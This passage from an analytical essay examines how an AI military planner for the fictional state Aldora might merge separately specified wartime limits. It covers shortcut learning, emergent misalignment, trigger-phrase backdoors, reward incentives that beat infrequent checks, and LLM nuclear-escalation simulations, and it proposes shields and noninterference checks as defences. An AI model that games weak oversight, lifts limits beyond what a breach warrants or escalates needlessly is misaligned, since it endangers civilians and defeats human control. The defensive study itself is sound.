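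This doesn't prove that a firewall kept gas out of the war, because a separate threat to answer gas with gas may have been enough. Each side had prepared to use gas and knew that the other could reply, and the bombing had shown how easily aircraft could reach a city. The case is still good evidence for separate triggers, because it suggests that a limit's own trigger can keep working after other limits have failed.

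The Shackling Crisis of 1942 is a smaller example. German forces had found that British and Canadian raiders had tied up captured Germans. In October Germany shackled more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners, and Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. Britain stopped in December, while Germany kept some prisoners in shackles for most of another year. The dispute stayed limited to the treatment of prisoners, even though the two sides' air forces were bombing each other's cities. The two sides later exchanged sick and wounded prisoners.

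In the same war, Germany kept the limit on how it treated prisoners towards its Western enemies but broke it towards the Soviet Union. *Gaming the Laws of War*, law professor Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4 percent of the Western soldiers in German camps died, compared with 57 percent of the Soviet ones, more than three million people. Morrow attributes the difference partly to ratification, since the Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners, though Nazi racial policy plainly mattered too. Brenn's conduct towards a third state may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct towards Aldora.

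### Answers that crossed from one limit to another

Japan explicitly tied the treatment of prisoners to bombing. Its Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 made air raids on Japan a crime for which captured airmen faced death or at least ten years in prison. In June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in the city of Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers there took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. Their leader, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the Act was supposed to prevent raids by frightening the airmen's mothers into opposing the war.

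The Act wrote a cross-limit response into law, but it failed as a deterrent, since the raids grew far heavier after 1942. By the time of the killings there were no more raids to deter, so revenge explains them better than deterrence. Morrow's test would probably not detect the link, because Japan abused Allied prisoners on a huge scale from the start of the war and its record on prisoners would have been terrible even without the Act.

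How often responses cross limits depends partly on how finely the limits are divided. In the First World War, Britain used its navy to cut off German trade. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone where its submarines would sink merchant ships, and defended this as a response to the blockade. Britain replied in March by stopping almost all goods going to or from Germany. Morrow's data count both blockade and submarine warfare as conduct at sea, so the exchange appears as a response within one issue. A planner with separate limits on blockading ports and sinking merchant ships would record it as a cross-limit response.

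The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which may be another case of a breach of one limit leading to a breach of a different one. Morrow counts a surprise attack without a declaration of war as a major violation, but his comparison between issues doesn't test this case because it leaves out declarations of war. The American motive is also uncertain. Japan depended on merchant shipping, and the campaign gave the United States a large advantage, so the attack may have been more of an opportunity to give the order than the reason for it. Japan's submarines did not retaliate against Allied merchant ships in the same way.

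In the Pacific, some breaches spread because one limit could not work without another. Japanese soldiers sometimes pretended to surrender and then opened fire, and American troops responded by ignoring white flags and taking few prisoners. Morrow's coding scheme puts misuse of a white flag under ceasefires and refusal to take prisoners under prisoners of war. But a soldier cannot safely accept a surrender if he cannot tell whether it is genuine, so keeping the two rules separate would not have helped the Americans. Designers should check which limits depend on each other in this practical way before giving each one its own trigger.

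### Recent exchanges over energy

In March 2025, under American pressure, Russia and Ukraine each agreed to stop attacking the other's energy facilities for 30 days. The agreement resembled Aldora's limit on power stations, but its terms were unclear from the start. The White House referred to "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin referred only to energy infrastructure, and the two countries disagreed about when the agreement took effect. Each soon accused the other of breaking it.

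Other kinds of attack continued throughout. A Russian missile strike on the city of Sumy on 13 April killed more than 30 people. Yet the two sides exchanged prisoners in March and April, while accusing each other of breaking the halt on energy strikes. The halt expired in mid-April and was not renewed. That autumn, Russia attacked Ukraine's power and gas systems heavily, and Ukraine struck Russian oil refineries.

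Prisoner exchanges thus continued despite attacks on cities and a dispute over the limit on energy strikes, as separate triggers would allow. But both governments wanted their own soldiers back, so they had reason to continue the exchanges without any threat. The month is weaker evidence about limits that require each side to give something up. It also provides no clear sequence of breach and response, because the two governments never agreed which attacks were breaches.

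Iran responded to the Israeli strike on South Pars in March 2026 by hitting the same class of target, but in Qatar. A record organised by issue would therefore show a matching response, while one organised by pairs of enemies might not.

### How the choice of cases misleads

A collection that includes only wars with at least one breach can reverse the real relationship between breaches. In the worked example, Brenn breaks B in 41 percent of the wars in which it breaks A and in only 8 percent of those in which it keeps A. But if historians write only about wars with at least one breach, Brenn will have broken B in every war they describe in which it kept A, because they leave out the wars in which it kept both.

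| Chance that Brenn breaks B | When it has broken A | When it has kept A |
|---|---|---|
| In all wars | 41% | 8% |
| In wars with at least one breach | 41% | 100% |

Breaches of different limits go together, though a reader of those histories would conclude that enemies break one limit instead of another. Morrow's data are better than a collection of famous cases because they include the 385 cases of full compliance. They still depend on written records, and the coders had almost none for some of the smaller wars.

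Official explanations also distort the record, because a government that wants to use a forbidden weapon will usually describe it as a response to something the enemy did. Germany called its submarine campaign a response to the British blockade, but it had military reasons for the campaign regardless. If Aldora's designers trained a planner on such explanations, they would overestimate how often breaches of one limit cause breaches of another.

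Chilton doubts how far Morrow's results extend to later conflicts. The theory draws heavily on the World Wars, the data leave out civil wars, and nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so ratification reveals less about a state's intentions than it once did. Even the World Wars give mixed evidence on whether breaches go together. On the Western Front of the Second World War, cities were left in ruins, but gas went unused and most prisoners survived. The same German government broke nearly every limit at once on the Eastern Front.

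## How a trained planner can merge conditions that were specified separately

A planner trained on the record of real wars would often encounter several breaches together, because governments that break one centrally controlled limit tend to break others. This does no harm if the designers write separate triggers as code, but a neural network trained on examples of correct conduct may learn to act on a shared compliance state that nobody specified.

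Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs match the examples or earn a high reward, regardless of which rule produces those outputs. When two rules give the same output in almost every example, training does little to favour the intended one.

### A rule that is almost always right

Suppose Aldora's designers prepare 1,000 simulated episodes of the war. Brenn breaches none of the four counterparts in 600 episodes, all four in 380, and exactly one in the other 20, with five episodes for each counterpart. The designers use the rule for separate triggers to label every episode. Each episode requires four decisions, one for each conditional limit, so there are 4,000 decisions in all.

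A policy that releases everything after any breach makes no errors in the first 980 episodes. In each of the other 20, it correctly releases the matching limit and wrongly releases the other three, for a total of 60 errors.

| Policy the network might learn | Correct decisions in training | Correct decisions after a lone breach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate triggers | 100% | 100% |
| Release everything after any breach | 98.5% | 25% |
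| Release everything after an attack on a power station, and ignore the other counterparts | 99.25% | 62.5% |
| Release everything after two or more breaches | 99.5% | 75% |

A planner using the simplest shared state would pass an acceptance test with a 98 percent pass mark, but it gets three of the four limits wrong after a single breach.

Two other faulty policies score even higher. One uses no information about satellites, the border line or the strait. The other is a tolerant shared state. In training, it errs only by failing to release the matching limit after a single breach, but after two or three breaches it would also release limits whose counterparts Brenn had kept. Which policy the network learns depends partly on how the designers score errors. The simplest shared state makes 60 wrongful releases, while the tolerant one makes 20 wrongful refusals, so the simplest scores better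 if the designers penalise a wrongful refusal more than three times as heavily as a wrongful release.

A large network could get all 4,000 decisions right either by learning separate triggers or by treating the lone breaches as 20 special cases. The two solutions would behave differently only when Brenn breached two or three counterparts, and the training set contains none of the 10 such combinations. A test on fresh episodes drawn in the same proportions would not contain them either. About 13 percent of random samples of 100 episodes would not even include a lone breach.

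Poor information strengthens the incentive to merge the conditions. Suppose Aldora's satellite sensor misses one attack in ten but never raises a false alarm, and the training labels record what Brenn really did. Brenn attacks a power station in 385 of the training episodes. In 380 of those it also attacks satellites, and the sensor misses 38 of these attacks; in the other five it leaves satellites alone. So when Brenn has attacked a power station and the satellite sensor shows nothing, the chance that it has also attacked satellites is 38 out of 43, or 88 percent. A network rewarded for accuracy should then release the satellite limit, even without a report of a satellite attack. This inference is sound for the wars in the training set, but it fails against an enemy that breaks only the limits it finds tempting to break.

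Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this kind of failure shortcut learning in a 2020 review. A network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere, such as the grass in photographs of cows. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Both results come from much simpler tasks than planning a campaign. Langosco's group also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common, so a planner may learn more from the 20 lone breaches than one would expect from so few.

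### One internal feature behind several limits

A planner that makes no mistakes in training can still have partly merged the separate conditions into one shared state. A network turns each report into a pattern of internal activity, and it can use the same pattern for several tasks. Reports of attacks on power stations, satellites and ships all describe an enemy that broke an understanding. If one internal feature responds to all of these reports and feeds into all four permissions, every breach brings the planner closer to lifting the other limits too.

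In a much simplified version, the planner gives each limit a score and releases it when the score reaches 1:

> score = 0.7 (only if the limit's own counterpart is breached) + 0.35 × (number of counterparts breached)

After a single breach, the matching limit scores 1.05 and lapses, while the other limits score 0.35 and hold. After four breaches, every limit scores 2.1 and lapses. The planner therefore gets all 1,000 training episodes right. It also handles two breaches correctly, because the two limits that Brenn has not breached score only 0.7. But after three breaches, the fourth limit scores 1.05, and the planner releases it even though Brenn has kept its side of that limit.

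Research on emergent misalignment suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The equivalent for Aldora would be a planner that became readier to mine the strait after being fine-tuned on many justified attacks on satellites.

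Several explanations from 2025 pointed to a single internal cause. Some researchers found internal features that they associated with a malicious persona. Others found that models trained on different harmful datasets had changed in nearly the same internal direction. If the limits on an AI planner worked like this, one general feature might lift them all.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then tested them on 822 varied prompts. They measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across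 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was close to zero.

Li and colleagues found a common direction only among datasets with a similar format. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its answers worse. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores.

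For Aldora, these results suggest that merging may be partial and uneven. A network may represent the limits on attacking power stations and on striking beyond the border line similarly, because both concern attacks on land targets. It may represent the limit on mining the strait differently. But if the designers write all their examples in one standard format, the network may represent the four limits more similarly than it would based on their subjects alone.

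Training may also reach the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which argues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. None of their strong runs behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data equally well. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and unrelated test questions.

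All these experiments trained a model on harmful material. In a war, by contrast, a breach changes only the reports that an already trained planner receives, and the planner's designers permit it to attack a satellite after the enemy attacks one. One of Betley's experiments is closer to a wartime trigger. The team trained models to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but only when the phrase was present. A planner could likewise wait correctly for a breach and then lift more limits than that breach was meant to lift.

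### Associations from the training text

Most of the planners described so far use language models, which learn from text before anyone trains them to plan. That text often treats an enemy's treachery as a reason for total war. A model could learn this association and apply it to Brenn, even if every example in its later training kept the four limits separate.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make a broader version of this argument. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to step back from a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while their doubts tend to stay private. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation of why models escalate in simulations,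 which they did not test. Their explanation also concerns how far a model escalates, rather than which limits it drops when it merges conditions.

Indirect evidence suggests that associations can change a model's choice when the facts stay the same. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 151 written scenarios, varied the details, and asked every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, they swapped the name of the state the model was advising. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Part of the difference may be good advice, since states have different nuclear doctrines. The researchers also could not tell whether the difference came from the original training text or from later training.

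*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. In one version, the state is already winning, so a launch is unnecessary. Varying only the language, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this version in English and Japanese and told it which language to reason in, with 30 runs for each combination.

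| Share of runs that launched | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Moral costs and civilian deaths appeared more often in the model's Japanese output, though neither was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with human suffering, but he could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models he tested showed no effect, and most of those launched almost every time in every language. Without the instruction about how to reason, the model launched in only 40 percent of English runs.

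The experiments show that a model's recommendation can depend on associations its users never mentioned, but neither experiment changed what the enemy had done. The argument also requires that a report of one breach bring up associations that lead the model to treat other limits as lifted, and that claim still lacks a direct test.

### A summary that loses the breach

A planner that runs for weeks cannot always keep every report in its context, so its designers may have software summarize the record each day and give the planner the summary. If the summary reduces "Brenn attacked one power station" to "enemy not complying", the planner has a shared compliance state even if its rule specifies separate triggers.

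Summarizing reduces 15 of the 16 combinations of kept and broken counterparts to the same three words, so even a planner with flawless separate triggers could not recover which limit to release. It would have to guess, and its training would bias it toward satellites whichever limit Brenn had broken, because Brenn attacked satellites in 385 of the 400 training episodes that contained any breach. Repeated summaries make the loss more likely. If each daily summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping the detail (an invented figure), the detail would survive 30 days only 21 percent of the time.

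Designers of crisis simulations have built similar arrangements for practical reasons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a separate language model summarised the consequences of the countries' actions, and its summary went into the next day's prompts. Most of the models also received a list of past actions, but GPT-4-Base could not take in that much text, so it received only the summaries.

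The newer simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) stores a shortened record of bad faith. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done in the last five turns. The program dropped older turns from this record, but if the opponent had gone far beyond its announcement with a nuclear-level action, it kept an entry in a separate "betrayal memory", which faded by about 15 percent a turn.

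In Payne's printed example, such an entry gives the turn and describes the event as a major nuclear escalation beyond stated intent, but omits what the opponent had announced and which action it took. After five turns, a model would still have a record of the betrayal but not its details. Payne added this memory to imitate how people remember intense events. He did not compare it with a fuller record, so we can't tell from his results how much it changed the models' choices.

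### Rewards for military success

Some designers may train a planner partly on whether its side wins. Releasing more limits gives the planner more operations to choose from, so its best available plan is never militarily worse. When the rules are ambiguous, this reward therefore favours the reading that releases more limits.

A penalty for wrongful strikes prevents the planner from merging the conditions only if it is large enough and the checkers apply it often enough. Suppose that, after a lone attack on a power station, a strike on Brenn's satellites would add 10 points to the planner's military score. The checkers catch one wrongful strike in 20 and deduct 100 points for it. The average penalty is 5 points per strike, so the planner gains by treating the satellite limit as lapsed. With a 100-point deduction, the checkers would have to catch at least one wrongful strike in ten to remove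 that gain.

Payne found that pressure to win can overcome a model's restraint, although he did not train the models and could only change their input. Nine of his games had no deadline before the 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline. When there was one, it won 75 percent of its games, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000.

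The two sets differed in more than the deadline. Each crisis had its own briefing, and two of the briefings with deadlines pushed the models towards using nuclear weapons. In one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other, the models had to consider all options. The rules of the game also gave territory to the side that escalated further. GPT-5.2's change of conduct is therefore good evidence that a model's restraint can depend on the stakes it reads about, but weaker evidence about the effect of time pressure itself.

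Jensen and colleagues tested milder pressure by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The other five showed no significant change, so designers cannot assume that this kind of pressure affects every model.

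### Why the crisis simulations leave the question open

None of these simulations was designed to study separate limits. Payne's models chose from a single ladder of 30 options, each with one value, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Suppose one side attacks installations deep in enemy territory and the other responds with a nuclear demonstration, a move from 90 to 250 on the ladder. For a planner with separate limits, that would be a cross-limit response, but the ladder values would be the same if it were a stronger response in kind. The game also has no rule that a particular enemy act releases a particular limit, so the models' choices can't be checked against a correct release.

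Payne's method also encouraged the models to form one overall opinion of the enemy. Before choosing an action, each model had to rate whether its opponent's conduct matched its announcements and whether the opponent carried out its threats. In one game, Claude concluded that its opponent's credibility was "shattered" after the opponent bluffed twice about nuclear weapons. A planner with separate triggers could hold the same opinion of Brenn and keep three limits in force, but Payne's games could not show whether a model would do so.

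The accidents in Payne's simulation are closer to Aldora's problem. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and to the opponent it looked deliberate. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. For the opponent, each one was a false alarm of the kind that could release Aldora's limits, and a large one could enter the betrayal memory as bad faith. Some models that had an accident planned to exploit the enemy's mistake. But because the only response was another step on the ladder, the games don't show whether a false alarm about one kind of act would release a different kind.

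Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games and threatened strategic strikes in 64 percent, but it never chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. In at least one of those games, it had tried to confine its strikes to military targets. These results are evidence against the most extreme kind of merging, in which a model that has broken one limit ignores all the others. They are weak evidence about separate triggers, because the limit that held was the one against the most destructive option, and a model that simply disliked that option would have behaved the same way.

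Panda and Reddie argue that games between models should not be treated as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment and these games produce data about models. This objection has less force here, since the question is how models behave, but their warning against reading too much into highly stylised settings still applies.

The simulation by Rivera and colleagues gave countries more variety, with 27 actions to choose from, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The researchers weighted the actions by severity and added them up, so their main measure also combines different kinds of act. But they published the underlying data, so somebody could check whether a cyberattack usually led to another cyberattack or to something else. Because no country in the simulation had promised to observe particular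 limits, the result would describe the models' habits, not whether they followed a rule.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they lowered its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0, the average escalation score fell by 48 percent. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent. Each change cut violent actions by more than 80 percent and posturing by more than 40 percent. Several kinds of escalation can therefore rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the enemy's conduct. An experimenter who changed both the breach and the wording of the prompt could mistake that general shift for merging.

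The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark varies more factors than the earlier simulations, but it does not vary which limit the enemy broke. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and the model can recommend a conventional or a nuclear response. A test for merging would need a matching scenario that differed only in which limit the enemy had broken. The benchmark's arms control questions offer only two answers, to cooperate or not, so a model cannot keep one commitment and suspend another. When the researchers let the models reject the listed answers in a small sample of these questions, 14 of 24 responses did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

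In the benchmark, a model's restraint in one area was a poor guide to its restraint in another, which does count against a single general tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation more often than any other model but refused arms control about 69 percent of the time. However, the benchmark tested different decisions in separate conversations, while a planner would have to keep its limits separate within a single war.

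### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by training planners whose correct rule they already know. They would generate simulated wars like Aldora's, label them by separate triggers, and train many planners that differ in four respects:

- the share of training episodes with a lone breach, which could be 0, 2 or 20 percent
- the starting point, either a language model or a network with no earlier training
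- the record of enemy conduct, either a complete list or a daily summary in prose
- the reward, either for correct releases alone or for military success as well.

These choices give 24 kinds of planner. The researchers would train each kind five times to allow for chance differences between runs, for a total of 120 planners. The first choice tests the main mechanism, and the other three test the effects of pretraining text, summaries and military reward. To test for shared features, the researchers could fine-tune some of the finished planners on justified releases of one limit and see whether the other limits weakened.

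They would then give every planner all 16 combinations of breaches, including the 10 that never occurred in training. They would mainly measure leakage, which is how much a planner's conduct under one limit changes when Brenn has breached only the counterpart of another. To rule out the possibility that the planner had misread the evidence, they would have to state as confirmed fact in each test which counterparts Brenn had kept, and separately ask the planner what it believed Brenn had done. A strike on satellites would also have to be militarily useful in every test, so that a planner that treated the satellite limit as lapsed would have a reason to propose one.

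The comparison needs many runs. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose a planner proposes striking satellites in 5 percent of runs when Brenn has breached nothing, and in 15 percent after an attack on a power station. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 140 independent runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should spread the runs over many scenarios, since repeated answers to one scenario are not independent.

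The test also needs a case where merging is certain. The researchers could create one by training a few more planners on labels from the simplest shared state. If the test found no leakage in those planners, it would be too weak to rule out merging in the others.

If leakage disappeared once lone breaches made up 20 percent of the training set, that would suggest the examples were the cause. If it persisted only in planners built on language models, it would probably come from the text those models were trained on earlier. If it appeared only with prose summaries, the problem might be in the record rather than the planner's rule. If a planner trained with no lone breaches still kept all four limits separate, that would be strong evidence against the main mechanism, because nothing in its examples would have distinguished separate triggers from a shared state.

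## What keeping the conditions apart requires, and how to test it

An experiment on 120 specially trained planners would show how limits come to merge, but Aldora's designers also need to know whether their own planner keeps its limits separate. To test this, they need an exact standard of separation, which computer security has had since the 1980s.

### An exact definition of a firewall

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced the idea of noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands changes what the second group can see. On a military computer, for example, the actions of a user cleared for secrets should not change what a user without that clearance sees.

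Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) restates the idea as a comparison of two runs of a system. The first run uses a full sequence of actions. The second uses the same sequence after deleting, or "purging", every action that should not affect a given user. If that user can tell the two runs apart, the system is not secure.

For Aldora, the events of the war replace the users' actions, and the permission under a limit replaces the screen. Let h be any history of the war, and let purgeᵢ(h) be the same history without the events that have no bearing on counterpart i. A firewall protects limit i if

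> permissionᵢ(h) = permissionᵢ(purgeᵢ(h)) for every history h.

This means permission under limit i must be the same in any two histories that match on counterpart i. Suppose Brenn hits a power station on day 3 and mines the strait on day 9, but leaves Aldora's satellites alone. Purging this history of everything unrelated to satellites leaves nothing, so the satellite limit must be in force on day 10, just as it was on day 1. The simplest shared compliance state fails the test because it releases the satellite limit after the full history but keeps it after the purged one.

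Designers who want some of the leverage of a linked threat can still use the definition, because it lets them state each link exactly. If power stations and the border line form a group, the purge for each limit keeps the events relevant to either. For a ladder, designers can use Goguen and Meseguer's conditional version, in which noninterference holds only while a stated condition is true. An attack on a power station might have no effect on the border line unless Brenn has continued such attacks for 30 days after a public warning. Rushby analyses systems in which secret information may reach a lower level only through a trusted "downgrader". Aldora could likewise let a breach over power stations affect the border line only if a named minister decides that it should.

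Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared formally verified computer systems and found that their definitions of noninterference differed, often in small ways that made it harder to say what each system guaranteed. Aldora's designers therefore have to choose their wording carefully and decide, for instance, whether "history" means what Brenn did or what Aldora has confirmed.

### Why the planner can still expect the worst

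The definition keeps what the planner may do separate from what it may believe. Goguen and Meseguer's model of a computer has a similar division. One part holds a table of what each user may do, and the other holds everything else, such as files and messages. Ordinary commands can read the table but not change it. In one of their examples, the commands that do change it work only when a designated security officer uses them.

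Aldora's table would have four entries, one for each conditional limit. The planner's forecasts would be kept outside the table, so they could change after any breach without altering it. A stricter definition that barred any change in the planner's conduct would forbid even defensive precautions.

The conditions are harder to keep apart when Aldora has to estimate whether a breach took place. Suppose an Aldoran satellite goes silent, and its last signals are 100 times more likely if it was attacked than if it malfunctioned. Before examining the signals, the planner puts the chance of an attack at 5 percent if Brenn has kept every limit so far, and at 20 percent if Brenn has just hit a power station (both figures are invented). The signals raise the chance to 84 percent if Brenn has kept every limit and to 96 percent if it has hit a power station. If the planner's threshold for releasing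 the satellite limit is 95 percent, it releases the limit only when Brenn has also hit a power station.

That reasoning is sound as a forecast, but it lets one breach help release another limit. Aldora can prevent this by fixing the starting figure at 5 percent for deciding what is permitted, while the planner uses 20 percent to decide where to put its defences. This means Aldora will sometimes keep a limit in force after a real attack, even though it had good reason to believe the attack had happened.

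### Separate reports and separate records

Suppose one language model reads all of Aldora's intelligence every morning and answers four questions, one about each counterpart. A report about a power station may influence the answer about satellites, even though the answers look separate. Security engineers have the same problem when they label data by origin and try to track the labels through a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), they can currently only assume that every input label applies to the output. By that standard, all four answers depend on every report.

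Aldora could instead run the model four times, each time showing it only the reports on one counterpart and asking one fixed question. *ActGov* (2026), a system for checking the actions of AI agents, similarly limits its language model to extracting particular facts in isolation. Written rules then decide whether the action may go ahead.

Four runs take more computation than one, and each lacks context that might have improved its answer. Somebody also has to sort the reports first, and some belong in two files, such as an intercepted order for a joint attack on power stations and satellites. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding which parts of a model's context to label separately among its unsolved challenges. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) writes its policies as conditions on labelled messages and actions, and Aldora could do the same. A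 report labelled only "satellites" could count towards releasing the satellite limit, while a report with two labels would go to a human analyst.

Even careful sorting leaves some links in place. Goguen and Meseguer warn that their approach does not cover forbidden information that a user infers from permitted information. A satellite report might mention that the control centre is running on its emergency generator, and the model could infer that Brenn had hit a power station.

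The planner should still read everything, because its forecasts need all the information, but it should not fill in the permission table. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that an agent's context can quickly collect so many restrictive labels that the agent can do little. One remedy keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context by passing it to a second, quarantined model. Aldora could do the reverse, letting information mix in the planner's context but not in the four assessments.

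The record of enemy conduct needs similar protection, since a prose summary can reduce four separate facts to one. Aldora could keep a file with one entry per counterpart, giving the act, the date, the evidence and the officer who confirmed it. The planner could read this file but not write to it, and no summary would replace it. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on AI agents, bases its checks only on the results of real tool calls and on what users have said, never on the model's own claims. Under such a rule, if the planner wrote that Brenn had abandoned all restraint, that sentence would not count as evidence.

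The designers would then have to specify what counts as evidence for each counterpart. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing long-running agents, notes that such detailed schemes are weaker than simple labels in that their guarantees depend on whether each individually written policy is correct and complete.

### A rule system outside the planner

Once the table exists, the rule for separate triggers is short enough to write as ordinary code. Aldora could place this code between the planner and the commander as a shield. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that rejects or modifies unsafe actions before they take effect, and credits the idea to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). Aldora's shield would compare each proposed operation with the table and reject it if a limit in force forbids it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies its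 shield during training, as a yes-or-no mask on the available actions at every step.

Inspectors can prove that a small rule system has firewalls. For each limit, they group the system's possible states into classes that look the same to that limit. Rushby's version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer then asks them to check that:

- two states that look the same to a limit give the same permission under it
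- any event that happens in two such states leaves them looking the same
- an event with no bearing on a limit's counterpart does not change how the state looks to that limit.

If all of this is true of each single step, the firewall holds for histories of any length. The check is easy when the table has separate entries, because the satellite entry is the only part of a state that affects the satellite limit, but a trained network has no such entries to inspect.

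Shields suit absolute rules best. Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that a classical shield always prevents the forbidden outcome and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. They prove that no shield can do both when the rule allows some probability of the outcome. In their example, the limit is 50 percent and events lead to one of two equally likely situations, each offering a safe action and a disastrous one. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one situation stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both does not. Because the shield sees only the situation that arises, it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through.

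Aldora should therefore write "the planner does not attack satellites" rather than "the planner accepts at most a 5 percent risk of damaging a satellite". The absolute rule is cruder, but the shield can enforce it exactly.

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that follows events and determines which reward a learner receives at each stage. Aldora's would have 16 states, one for each combination of breaches. It could teach the planner the rule for separate triggers, but it would not stop a forbidden act. *Sapien* (2026) compiles a policy into an automaton that blocks forbidden acts. The automaton checks each action an agent proposes and changes state after an allowed action is complete. When it rejects an action, it reports which condition failed. This feedback helps a planner correct a mistake, but it could also help the planner find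 a version of the forbidden act that passes the check.

Checks of this kind are fast. *NOMOS* reports that each decision takes microseconds and requires no calls to a language model. When its developers rebuilt a rival system that uses a language model as the checker, the rebuilt system made 347 calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and increased the average running time by 74 percent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that fixed checks can also help agents complete their tasks, because a forbidden action sometimes does damage that the agent cannot repair. Both papers tested routine office work, where software can usually identify an action exactly.

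Operations in war are harder to classify, and the main burden of using a shield is specifying which limit covers each one. An order to strike a building, for example, does not show that the building controls satellites. The planner would have to submit each operation in a fixed form, and Aldora's staff would have to match known targets to limits beforehand and review any target not on the list. If a trained model did the matching, it might merge the categories the shield was supposed to separate. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that a rule system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete.

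Events may also invalidate the assumptions behind the rules. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects such failures while it runs, repairs its specification and rebuilds itself. Aldora would benefit from the detection, but automatic repair is more dangerous here because software would rewrite the terms of Aldora's restraint during a war.

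### Training the planner to keep limits apart

A shield can only remove forbidden options, so if the planner responds to every breach with proposals that the shield rejects, the commander will have little to choose from. Training can also help with violations that the shield fails to recognise.

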